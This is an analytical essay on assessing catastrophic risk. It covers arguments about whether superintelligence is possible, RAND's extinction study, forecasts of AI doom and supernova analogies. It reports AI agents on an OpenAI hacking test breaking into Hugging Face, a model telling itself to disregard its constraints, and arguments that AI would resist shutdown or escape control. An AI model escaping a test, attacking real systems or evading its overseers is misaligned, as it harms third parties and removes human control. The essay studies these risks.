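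Alexander then said that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. Walter Wagner used the same rule for the collider, but the result depends on how the assessor divides up the possibilities. An assessor who started with "disaster, great benefit or little change" would give disaster a probability of one third. Complete ignorance justifies neither a low probability nor a high one, so an assessor has to look for evidence about mechanisms and similar cases, even if it is weak.

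Hansson's work shows that studies can find no effect from a chemical that kills far more people than anyone would accept. Studies of human populations can reliably detect a hazard only if it raises the rate of a disease by at least about a tenth. The lifetime risk of dying from a common illness such as coronary heart disease is around 10 per cent, so an exposure that raised it to 11 per cent could escape notice while killing one in every hundred people exposed. Most people would start to worry at risks between a hundred and ten thousand times smaller than that.

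### Multiplying the steps

Many disasters need several things to go wrong, and people tend to find a detailed story more convincing than a bare one. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1982 with professional forecasters. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The second group gave the higher probability, although the invasion and the break together can't be more likely than the break alone. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps corrects this mistake, but only if the assessor uses the right ones:

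*P*(all steps) = *P*(step 1) × *P*(step 2 | step 1) × *P*(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

The probability of each step after the first has to be estimated as if the earlier steps had already happened. People often estimate each step as things look today instead. In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. He gave Trump about a 50 per cent chance at each stage, or about 2 per cent overall, and Trump won the nomination the next year. One result can't prove a 2 per cent estimate wrong, but the method was faulty. A candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be well above one half.

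An assessor could underestimate the risk from mirror bacteria by treating the steps to a catastrophe as independent. Suppose she lists five steps: someone builds the bacteria, they escape, they spread outdoors, they cause deadly infections, and attempts to stop them fail. If she gives each step a 20 per cent chance, the chance of all five is about 1 in 3,000. But once one laboratory had built the bacteria, others would probably copy it, so she might raise the chance of an escape to 80 per cent. If the bacteria then spread outdoors because nothing could digest them, our immune systems would be more likely to struggle with them too, for the same chemical reason. Raising each of the last two steps to 60 per cent brings the chance of all five to about 1.2 per cent, 36 times the first estimate.

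Even a correct product gives the probability of only one route to disaster. Someone might also release the bacteria on purpose. If that route had a separate 1 per cent chance of leading to the same catastrophe, the total would be about 2 per cent. These percentages are invented. An assessor who thought that mirror bacteria would starve outdoors could reasonably give the third step such a low probability that the accidental route's probability would be close to zero, but she would still have to work out whether the bacteria would starve inside a person.

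## Does any law rule out superintelligent AI, or human extinction caused by it?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with everyone's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on giving AI systems the goals their makers intend, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. The computer scientist Cal Newport quoted both men in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* and soon afterwards published *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*.

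Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. The fear that it will cause human extinction combines three claims: that superintelligence can exist, that people could lose control of it, and that it could kill everyone. A law of nature might rule out one claim but not the others, so each needs a separate assessment.

The danger would remain even if people kept control of a superintelligent AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts worry about people using very powerful AI as a weapon as well as losing control of it. Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger is the power a superintelligence would give whoever directs it. He thinks many people mistakenly dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue machine implausible.

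### What the brain proves

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on about 20 watts, and can prove theorems and plan wars. Its existence shows that no law of nature rules out a physical object with human-level intelligence. It is much weaker evidence that superintelligence is possible, because nobody has ever observed anything that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly everything. Similarly, the ribosome shows that a molecular machine can build proteins, but not that one can build steel. The brain also consists of living cells that learn for years inside a body, so its existence doesn't show that a computer could do the same work.

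The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence, argues in *The Problem* (2024) that AI could surpass human intelligence. Evolution did not shape the brain for science, and the width of the birth canal limited its size, whereas engineers can make a computer bigger by connecting more chips. Transistors switch at least ten million times as fast as neurons fire, although MIRI accepts that they use far more energy. Within about a year, programs that play the board game Go went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest every time.

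These facts make it unlikely that human ability is a natural limit, but they don't show how far a machine could exceed it. One transistor does much less than one neuron, so the factor of ten million doesn't measure how much faster a machine could think. Go also suits computers unusually well, because a program can be given the exact rules and play millions of games against itself. A program that designs drugs has to wait for people to grow cells for testing.

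Some philosophers doubt that "superintelligence" has a clear meaning, because intelligence may be a bundle of separate abilities with no common scale. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, mentions a reply from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a mind with the same thoughts as a person, but a trillion times faster, could be called superintelligent without settling how to measure intelligence. The paper adds that the danger may not require superintelligence, since millions of human-level AIs in charge of factories and weapons could also come into conflict with people. Engineers can already run as many copies of a trained program as they have chips for, so it matters less whether intelligence has a common scale.

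### Gödel's theorem and the mind

The best-known attempt to show that machines can't match the mind uses a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) claimed that the theorem refutes mechanism, the view that minds are machines.

The theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms with fixed rules for deriving new statements. In any consistent system that can handle simple arithmetic, Gödel constructed a formula that means, in effect, "This formula is unprovable in the system." As Lucas explains, if the system could prove the formula, the formula would be false, and a consistent system can't prove falsehoods. The system therefore can't prove the formula, which makes the formula true. Lucas then argued that a computer follows fixed rules and so amounts to a formal system. He concluded that no computer is equivalent to a human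 mathematician's mind, because for every computer there is a formula that it can't prove but the mathematician can see is true. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and concluded that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can reproduce.

The weak point is the assumption that the system is consistent. The mathematician knows that the formula is true only if she knows that the system never contradicts itself, and nobody could check this for a program complicated enough to imitate a mathematician. All she knows is that the formula is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove that conditional statement too. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960. Megill concludes in *Are We Paraconsistent?* that the argument establishes at most that either we are not computers of the standard kind or our reasoning tolerates contradictions.

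Other critics accept more of the argument but still deny its conclusion. Coder (2003) replied in *Gödel's Theorem and Mechanism* that the theorem would prove at most that some minds are not machines. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* points out that a mathematician's flash of insight is itself a physical process. A computer could in principle simulate that process, and the simulation's steps need not look like those of a proof.

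Even if the Lucas-Penrose argument succeeded, it would do little to rule out dangerous AI. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, a successful version would refute the idea that a machine could have all the cognitive abilities of a human. But a machine that can't recognise certain truths of logic might still design a virus or deceive a bank. And if Penrose is right that the brain uses unknown physics, engineers might learn to build devices that use it too.

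In a comment that Newport posted under his second essay, a reader used Gödel's theorem to argue that superintelligent machines "are not possible, by any definition". The commenter first defined a superintelligence as a machine that makes no mistakes and exceeds humans in every area. The commenter later considered machines that merely make fewer mistakes than people, and accepted that they would outperform people at most valuable work, but said they should be called something else. Whatever they are called, these machines are the kind that people who fear superintelligence are afraid of.

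### Complex systems and hard problems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that no computer can reproduce human intelligence, because the brain is a complex system. In a complex system, such as the weather or an economy, the parts keep changing how they affect one another, and small differences can grow until they dominate the result. Landgrebe and Smith say that no mathematical model can capture such a system accurately enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that a computer can run only mathematical models.

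They are right that nobody can predict in detail what a particular brain will do. But a machine can match what a brain achieves without modelling how the brain works. IBM's computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess without a model of his brain. Simon Newcomb made a similar mistake about aeroplanes, as did Richard Smalley about assemblers. Each ruled out one way of building a machine and concluded that it couldn't be built at all.

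Landgrebe and Smith also made a testable claim when they subtitled a 2019 paper *Why Turing machines cannot pass the Turing test*. In that test, a judge holds typed conversations and has to tell the computer from the human. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to play a character, picked the program as the human 73 per cent of the time. A program trained on text can therefore do much of what Landgrebe and Smith's argument seemed to exclude, although five minutes is an easy version of the test and passing it doesn't prove understanding.

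Iris van Rooij and five colleagues base their argument instead on how long a computation takes. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they accept that a computer could in principle think like a person, but ask whether engineers could ever find the right program by machine learning. They imagine an engineer working in ideal conditions, with as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. She has to find a program of limited length that responds as a human might, at least slightly more often than random choice. The team proved that a fast method for this task would also quickly solve NP-hard problems.

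Most computer scientists believe that no fast method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem. If the work doubles with each item added, a problem with 300 items takes about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

In a reply the same year, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy pointed out that the proof treats human behaviour as if it could follow any pattern. Real behaviour follows particular patterns that a learning method may be able to exploit. A task that is hopeless in the worst case can still be manageable in practice. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a neural network of three units is hard in the worst case, yet engineers now routinely train networks with billions of adjustable connections. The proof also concerns machines that behave like humans, but a program can be dangerous without doing so, just as the best Go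 programs win with moves no professional would have played.

None of these arguments rules out superintelligence. Each combines real mathematics with a further premise about consistency, imitation or the worst case, and the argument fails if that premise is false.

### The limits of computing

Physics does limit what any computer can do. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat,

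*E* = *kT* ln 2,

where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts would pay for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. A common rough estimate is that matching the brain takes 10¹⁵ operations per second. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, Landauer's limit would allow about 7,000 times as much computing on the same power.

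The speed of light is another limit. No signal can travel more than 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, which delays communication between the parts of a large computer. But the fastest nerve signals travel at only about 100 metres per second, roughly three million times slower than light. Neither limit comes close to ruling out a machine that thinks faster than a person or on a larger scale.

The same physics does rule out some powers that people attribute to a superintelligence. It could not read a message encrypted with a 256-bit key by trying every possible key on an ordinary, non-quantum computer. If each attempt erased a single bit at room temperature, the search would need more than a trillion times the energy the Sun will emit in its lifetime. It also could not search all possible proteins. It could not forecast the weather on a given day next year, because tiny measurement errors would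 grow until the forecast was useless. A superintelligence would need shortcuts for such problems, and some may have none, so it could fail at many things while still being far more capable than any person.

### Newport's fairy tale

Newport says that nobody has any idea how to build superintelligent machines, that "we don't even know if they're possible", and that if they are possible, many key innovations still lie ahead. The first statement is a claim about technical feasibility, the second an admission of ignorance and the third a forecast. The phrase "fairy tale" suggests that superintelligence is impossible, but none of these statements amounts to that claim, and a lack of proof that it is possible doesn't show that it is impossible.

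In his first essay, Newport makes a more specific argument about the systems AI companies are building now. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained to continue text. An LLM-powered agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly sends such a model its goal, requests the next step, and carries it out. Newport does not believe these agents could become superintelligent on their own, because the underlying models' abilities are uneven and more limited than companies suggest in their announcements. He may be right, but his argument covers only one design, and the companies hope to use these agents to discover better ones.

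Newport calls that hope a "warmed-over" version of recursive self-improvement, an idea from the 1960s in which AI systems design better AI systems, and those design better ones still. The idea's age is no evidence against it. How fast AI would improve this way depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. If the first new generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations will fit into two years, until some physical limit intervenes. If each takes twice as long as the one before, ten generations will take 1,023 years. Nobody has measured which pattern holds over many generations, so self-improvement is a reason to take superintelligence seriously, but not proof that it is coming.

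One reader answered Newport by citing ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that humans can solve. According to this reader, the best AI systems could not score above 2 per cent early in 2026 and had completely solved the test by September. Even if "completely" is too strong, such a fast rise should reduce confidence that progress will soon stop. But it doesn't show how many innovations separate these systems from superintelligence, because nobody has a list of what is missing.

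### Could people lose control?

The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to argue that an AI would have to want to kill us, and that it isn't clear an AI can want anything. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) now counts this among the arguments that come to mind first and that specialists answered long ago. One answer is that wanting may not matter, since a chess program probably wants nothing and still takes its opponent's queen if that helps it win.

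Cappelen and colleagues give reasons why a powerful AI's goals might conflict with ours. Companies will train AI workers to help them beat competitors, so the systems will learn to pursue some people's interests against others'. Nearly any goal requires energy and materials, which humans also need. An AI will also be more likely to achieve almost any long-term goal if nobody can switch it off. These reasons make conflict plausible, but they don't show that it would be violent or that the AI would win. Cappelen and colleagues themselves note that an AI doesn't have to be perfectly virtuous for us to survive, as long as it has no interest in destroying us.

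They are more pessimistic about supervision. Human overseers make mistakes, off switches fail, and people who find one system safe will go on to build a more powerful one. Over thousands of years, small risks add up. If the chance of losing control were 0.1 per cent every year, the chance of losing it at least once in a thousand years would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the yearly risk never falls. If it started at 0.1 per cent and fell by one per cent of its value each year, the total risk would stay below 10 per cent over any length of time. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety would keep improving so steadily, because existing precautions could be inadequate for each new ability for a while.

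In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued that nobody can guarantee that a superintelligence will stay contained, because no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. The theorem is sound, but it doesn't show that control is impossible, because engineers don't have to run every possible program. They can run only programs they are able to check, or limit what a program can access. Gödel's theorem likewise doesn't show that superintelligence is impossible.

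### What happened at Hugging Face

The best-known evidence about whether people can control AI comes from July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI was running the agents to see how well they could do on a test of hacking skills. Scripps News reports that senators from both parties questioned the company about the breach, and that in September OpenAI announced further cases of its models misbehaving. In one, an unreleased model told itself to disregard its normal constraints.

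Newport blames OpenAI, which he says gave the agents hacking tools, removed the usual restrictions and let them run for long periods without supervision. He compares this to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing. He also cites an OpenAI scan of tens of millions of records from ordinary coding agents, which found no serious incidents. If the scan would have caught any that occurred, finding none in ten million records means the rate is below about 3 in 10 million, with 95 per cent confidence. That is good evidence about coding agents in ordinary use but almost no evidence about unsupervised agents with hacking tools.

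The incident shows that current AI agents can escape a test and attack a real target. But these agents were not superintelligent, and OpenAI had set them to do well on a hacking test, not to hurt anyone. One failure of a badly guarded test does not show that all future safeguards will fail. People recovered from this attack, but that is weak evidence that they would recover from one by a far more capable system, which might hide its tracks and copy itself elsewhere. Newport thinks the episode points to "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". That is a reasonable description of the near future, but his argument for it depends on the forecast that superintelligence is a long way off.

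### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Even if people lost control of an AI, it would have to kill more than eight billion people spread over every continent to cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, studied this problem with an engineer and a mathematician. As Vermeer explains in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse of civilisation as extinction.

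Nuclear weapons did not meet RAND's test for a threat that could cause human extinction. The nine nuclear states have more than 12,000 warheads, but people are too dispersed for the explosions to reach everyone. Even if an AI aimed the warheads at the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. This is the closest RAND came to ruling out a threat, because the argument compares a measured quantity with the amount needed for extinction. However, it applies to today's arsenal, and the world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986.

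Vermeer's team found disease harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to restore the species. To leave fewer than 4,000 survivors, it would have to kill about 99.99995 per cent. The team nevertheless thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed almost everyone it reached. The AI would then have to find and kill the isolated groups that remained. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the team's report at length, adds that as people died, nobody would be left to run the power stations and data centres, so the AI would almost certainly shut down too. The team could not decide whether the scenario was likely, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

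The third scenario was deliberate global warming. Some industrial gases trap thousands of times as much heat as the same mass of carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the Earth uninhabitable. RAND called this a true extinction threat that might falsify the hypothesis, although the team could not see what an AI would contribute. Someone would have to manufacture the gases on an enormous scale and hide both the factories and the warming.

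In all three scenarios, an AI would need to aim for extinction, have access to machinery in the physical world, survive without human maintenance, and be able to persuade or deceive people. RAND concluded that extinction by these methods was implausible unless somebody intended it, and very difficult even then. Combining methods would make extinction easier. A pathogen would not need to kill as many people if nuclear strikes on the surviving cities followed, and a small group of survivors might die out in the next natural disaster.

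RAND's statement that it could not rule out extinction describes the limits of what its team could establish, and on its own it is a mere possibility argument. The obstacles RAND describes are real, but most of them are not laws of nature. For example, AI needs human maintenance today because no robots can mine, build and repair everything that computers depend on, but that may change. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an AI that had taken permanent control would not need exotic weapons, because it could order some people to kill others and take as long as it liked. This is a good answer to the view that extinction requires a single overwhelming blow. But it assumes that an AI has already taken control of the world, and RAND's obstacles would make that difficult too.

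### Five answers to "But how?"

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at Toronto who won a Fields Medal in 2026, sort the ways AI could lead to the killing of all or nearly all humans into five classes. In one class nobody intends to kill, and in the other four the intention belongs to a state, another institution, individuals or the AI itself. Every such case fits at least one of the five classes.

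In the scenario about states, armies of drones are programmed to retaliate whenever an enemy crosses a line. One small violation triggers an automatic response that crosses another line, and the exchange escalates into a world war. In the scenario about institutions, a robotics company at war with its own government vaccinates its staff, releases a disease, and then fails to negotiate a truce.

Their unintentional scenario conflicts most directly with RAND's conclusion that extinction is implausible without intent. Robots take over nearly all work and gain legal rights, including the right to earn money and vote. Landowners find that solar panels to power machines pay better than crops, and gradually cover the farmland with panels. People can no longer afford food or outvote the robots, and most of them starve, although nobody intended to kill them. RAND based its conclusion on three other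 scenarios.

Critch and Tsimerman's classes cover every case by definition, so we can't infer from the classification how likely any class is. Critch and Tsimerman use their stories to answer the complaint that nobody can say how AI might kill everyone, but each story includes many details that might not come true. The farmland story, for example, requires governments to grant rights to robots and then let their own citizens starve. The stories are better read as illustrations of kinds of danger than as forecasts.

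### Does anyone have to say how?

In a CNN report that Scripps News carried in September 2026, specialists discussed how software could kill billions of people. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, said that making a pathogen is like assembling Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the model. He said that blueprints for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but laws and controls on supplies stop most people from using them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that nuclear weapons facilities have no connection to the public internet. She mentioned Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities only after entering on a USB drive. A person can therefore carry software into an isolated facility, and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggested that a superintelligence could trick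 someone into making a virus for it.

Khlaaf objected mainly to the form of the claim. "Scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments," she said. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, considers the method irrelevant. He said he worries about the sort of AI that could start with almost nothing and end up with its own weapons or something more advanced, rather than about an AI taking our nuclear weapons.

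Soares is right that people can sometimes predict a result without predicting how it will come about. A beginner who plays a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing a single move the grandmaster will make. But the beginner has good evidence for this, because grandmasters have beaten practically all of the many beginners they have played. Nobody has a record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence. The result also depends on the game, since a child who has learned the right moves at noughts and crosses can draw against any opponent, however intelligent. Soares therefore needs evidence that the real world is more like chess, and that people couldn't secure something like a draw by guarding laboratories, power supplies and factories.

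*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) quotes MIRI's claim that a superintelligence "will be able to destroy us". RAND's findings don't support a claim this definite, but they don't refute it either, because RAND examined only three known methods. If MIRI's supporters answer every obstacle by saying that the AI would think of something else, no study of obstacles could count against them, and Khlaaf's objection is justified. Larsen's forecast is also hard to test, because he says superintelligence will arrive unless people take deliberate steps to stop it. If it doesn't arrive, he can credit those steps.

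Other parts of the argument are easier to test. Researchers can measure whether AI systems resist being switched off, whether they speed up AI research, and whether they can guide a beginner through difficult laboratory work. If systems became much more capable and still never hid their actions or broke out of isolation, the argument that people could lose control of them would be weaker. The attack on Hugging Face strengthens that argument. Xing wants a chain of physical evidence before governments legislate. That is a fair standard for costly laws, but Hansson's reasons for acting on weaker evidence apply to cheap precautions.

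### Stories of survival

Cappelen and colleagues ask people who expect humanity to survive to explain how, rather than asking those who expect extinction to explain how it would happen. They find four main answers. Scientific barriers might prevent anyone from building an extremely powerful AI. Humanity might ban it, perhaps after a frightening accident. Powerful systems might have goals that don't lead them to destroy us. Or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure, each estimated assuming the earlier ones have failed.

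If each of the four safeguards has a 50 per cent chance of success, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. It rises to 66 per cent if each has only a 10 per cent chance, and falls to 1 in 10,000 if each has a 90 per cent chance. Cappelen and colleagues consider 1 in 10,000 far too optimistic and put the probability at 5 per cent or more. They note that even someone who is 80 per cent confident that nobody will ever build such an AI must be at least 75 per cent confident in the remaining safeguards to keep the probability to 5 per cent, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

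The method is useful because it makes optimists say what they are relying on, but the result depends on how many safeguards an assessor lists. A fifth safeguard with a 50 per cent chance of working would halve the estimate from 6 per cent to 3 per cent, and Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that other survival stories may exist. Their model already includes RAND's obstacles, because they define an "extremely powerful" AI as one with the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. An assessor convinced by RAND's study should therefore raise the probability of a scientific barrier and leave the probabilities of the other safeguards unchanged.

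Dividing the disaster into steps, instead of the escape, can push the answer the other way, because multiplying the probabilities of many necessary steps tends to give a small number. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six steps towards a catastrophe from power-seeking AI and got about 5 per cent by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10 per cent. His result is close to that of Cappelen and colleagues, but this isn't independent confirmation, because both sets of numbers came from philosophers' own judgement.

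### Where the percentages come from

Published estimates differ enormously, partly because they cover different outcomes and periods. The table includes two results from the 2022 forecasting tournament and one from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers.

| Source | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (2022) | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
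| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers (2023) | Extinction or a similarly severe, permanent loss of power | No date | 5% (median) |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy | A few thousand years | At least 5% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI wipes out humanity | 20 years | 10% |
| Evan Hubinger (2026) | AI kills all humans | 10 years | More than 10% |

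The gap is even wider when the risk is spread evenly over time. Hubinger's figure comes to at least 1 per cent a year and the superforecasters' to about 0.005 per cent, some 200 times less. Individuals are not always consistent either. MIRI quotes both Hinton's 10 per cent and a remark from April 2024 in which he put the existential threat at more than 50 per cent. Soares calls extinction the most likely outcome. Newport gives no number, and Vermeer's team doubted that such predictions were much use to policymakers.

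None of these figures is a measured frequency, because nobody has built a superintelligence and human extinction would leave no one to record it. As a starting point for an estimate, *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) collects sets of events that an AI takeover might belong to, but it does not recommend the results as the final word. The estimate depends almost entirely on which set is chosen. No invention has wiped out humanity, so the frequency among inventions is zero. But every other human species alive when ours spread across the world has disappeared, although nobody is sure how much our ancestors contributed.

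The figures are therefore degrees of belief, and the talk *Will AI end everything?* is subtitled "a guide to guessing". People who fear AI most may be more likely to take jobs in AI safety, so a specialist's high estimate may partly reflect why they chose the field. Superforecasters underestimated recent progress in AI, and nobody has been able to score their forecasts of extinction. Their 0.38 per cent, the lowest estimate in the table, is still thousands of times higher than the limit of 1 in 10 million that Huw Price took from air travel, so it is not low enough to dismiss the danger.

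## What do comparisons with supernovae and asteroids show about AI?

People who argue about a danger with no track record often compare it with one that is easier to picture. Some have compared the danger from AI with an asteroid strike or overpopulation on Mars, and others with pandemics and nuclear war. Such a comparison helps only if we know why the other danger is large or small. A supernova, the explosion of a star, is a useful first example because "the risk from a supernova" can mean two things. It can mean the risk that the Sun will explode, which is physically impossible, or that a nearby star will, which is possible but very unlikely.

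### Why the Sun cannot explode

Fusion heats the core of a star, and the pressure of the hot gas stops the star from collapsing under its own gravity. A star with at least eight times the Sun's mass gets hot enough to fuse heavier and heavier elements until its core consists of iron. Fusing iron releases no energy, so nothing replaces the heat that the core loses. Once the core exceeds about 1.4 times the Sun's mass, it collapses in less than a second, and the collapse releases enough energy to blow the rest of the star apart.

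Astronomers have tested the minimum mass by searching old images for stars that later exploded. In 2009 Stephen Smartt reviewed these searches and put the minimum at about eight solar masses, give or take one. The Sun is far below that. In about five billion years it will swell, shed its outer layers and become a white dwarf with roughly half its present mass.

The other main type of supernova starts with a white dwarf and a close companion star. The white dwarf pulls gas from the companion or merges with it, and runaway carbon fusion then destroys the whole star. The Sun is not yet a white dwarf, and it will have no companion when it becomes one, since the nearest star is more than four light-years away. This exclusion argument is sound because it covers both main ways stars explode, and the Sun falls far short of the conditions for either.

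### How often does a nearby star explode?

A supernova elsewhere could still harm life on Earth. Its radiation would break up nitrogen molecules high in the atmosphere, and the resulting nitrogen oxides would destroy much of the ozone that protects us from ultraviolet light. In 2003 Neil Gehrels and colleagues calculated that a supernova would have to be within about 26 light-years to double the ultraviolet light reaching the ground. Brian Thomas and Alexander Yelland suggested in 2023 that a supernova could be harmful from about 65 light-years away.

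To find out how often a star explodes that close, Alexis Quintana and two colleagues (2025) counted the hot, massive stars within about 3,300 light-years of the Sun. They found 24,706, and used models of how such stars age to estimate how often they explode. Within 65 light-years of the Earth, the answer was about 2.5 explosions per billion years. The chance per century is therefore about

2.5 × 100 / 1,000,000,000 = 1 in 4 million.

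This covers only the explosions of massive stars, which are the more common type. It also depends heavily on the distance chosen. The older estimate of the harmful distance, 26 light-years, gives a sphere with about a sixteenth of the volume, so the chance would be roughly 1 in 60 million.

These figures are averages over the Earth's history, including periods when the solar system passed close to groups of young, massive stars. We can estimate the risk for the coming century more accurately by checking which stars are near us now. A star of eight solar masses within 65 light-years would be one of the brightest we can see, and there is no such star. Spica, one of the nearest stars massive enough to explode, is about 250 light-years away. A star at that distance could not reach us in time, because at a typical speed of 20 kilometres per second it would travel less than a hundredth of a light-year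 in a century.

White dwarfs are faint, but astronomers have catalogued nearly all of those within 65 light-years. The nearest, Sirius B, is on average about as far from its companion star as Uranus is from the Sun, so it cannot draw in enough gas to explode. In 2025 James Munday and colleagues reported a pair of white dwarfs about 160 light-years away that are spiralling together and will explode in about 23 billion years.

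Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who co-wrote the argument about flawed safety proofs, estimated a chance of about 1 in a billion that a stellar explosion will end humanity or ruin its future this century. His figure is much lower than 1 in 4 million partly because astronomers know of no nearby candidate and partly because losing ozone would not necessarily kill everyone.

### A test for comparisons

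In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse divided the features of an analogy into those the two things share, those they don't share, and those nobody has checked yet. An analogy is useful when it draws attention to the third group, but it misleads when someone assumes that two things that share one feature must share another. For example, a supernova and a rogue AI could both be catastrophic, but that doesn't mean they are equally rare.

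To test a comparison, we can ask which property the two dangers supposedly share, why the familiar danger has it, and whether the same reason applies to AI. The property is usually that the danger is impossible, rare, distant, beyond our control or catastrophic. Four facts about a danger decide most cases:

| Danger | Is there a known rate? | Is the mechanism settled? | Do people decide whether it happens? | How fast does the evidence change? |
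|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby supernova | Yes, roughly | Yes | No | Over decades |
| Large asteroid | Yes | Yes | Only if they can deflect it | Slowly, as surveys find more |
| Pandemic | Roughly, for natural ones | Yes | Partly | Within weeks of an outbreak |
| Nuclear war | No | Yes for the explosions, less so for the climate | Yes | Within days in a crisis |
| Extinction caused by AI | No | No | Yes | From month to month |

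AI catastrophe has no known rate, and guesses about its probability differ enormously. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that nine expert forecasters in 2023 put the chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5 per cent. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99 per cent, according to Axios. The Irish Times also quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who concluded in a recent book that such predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". Astronomers' estimates of supernova rates usually differ by a factor of a few, and astronomers can settle the disagreement by counting more stars.

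How AI would cause human extinction is just as unsettled. CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* covers five rival scenarios, including a machine that turns everything into paperclips, a new bioweapon, and a method that no human could imagine.

Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports two claims made within about a week of each other. A mathematician at Anthropic said he believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, with the help of the company's model. The head of AI at Meta then wrote that superintelligence "is arriving". Nobody had verified the proof, and the second claim is a forecast by someone whose company builds AI. Even so, anyone assessing AI risk has to check such claims as they appear, which isn't necessary for supernova risk because last year's figures are still safe to use.

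### Has anyone compared AI with a supernova?

No prominent participant in the debate appears to have dismissed the danger from AI by likening it to a supernova. The closest well-documented example is AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), an article about Ord's book *The Precipice*. It groups stellar explosions with asteroids and supervolcanoes as dangers that deserve research but "shouldn't really keep us up at night", and contrasts them with the dangers people create themselves, which worry Ord far more. Ord was using natural disasters to show how large the human-made risks are.

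Comparing worry about AI to worry about a supernova could mean several things. If it means that both dangers are impossible, as an explosion of the Sun is, the comparison fails because no known law rules out superintelligence. If it means that both are rare, it needs a rate for AI, and there isn't one. Even the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is about 15,000 times the average chance of a harmful supernova in a century. If it means that there is no point in worrying about what we can't control, this is true of stars, but people decide whether to build an AI, how to test it and what to connect it to. The two dangers might be equally catastrophic, but that doesn't show how likely either one is.

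### Icebergs and frozen seals

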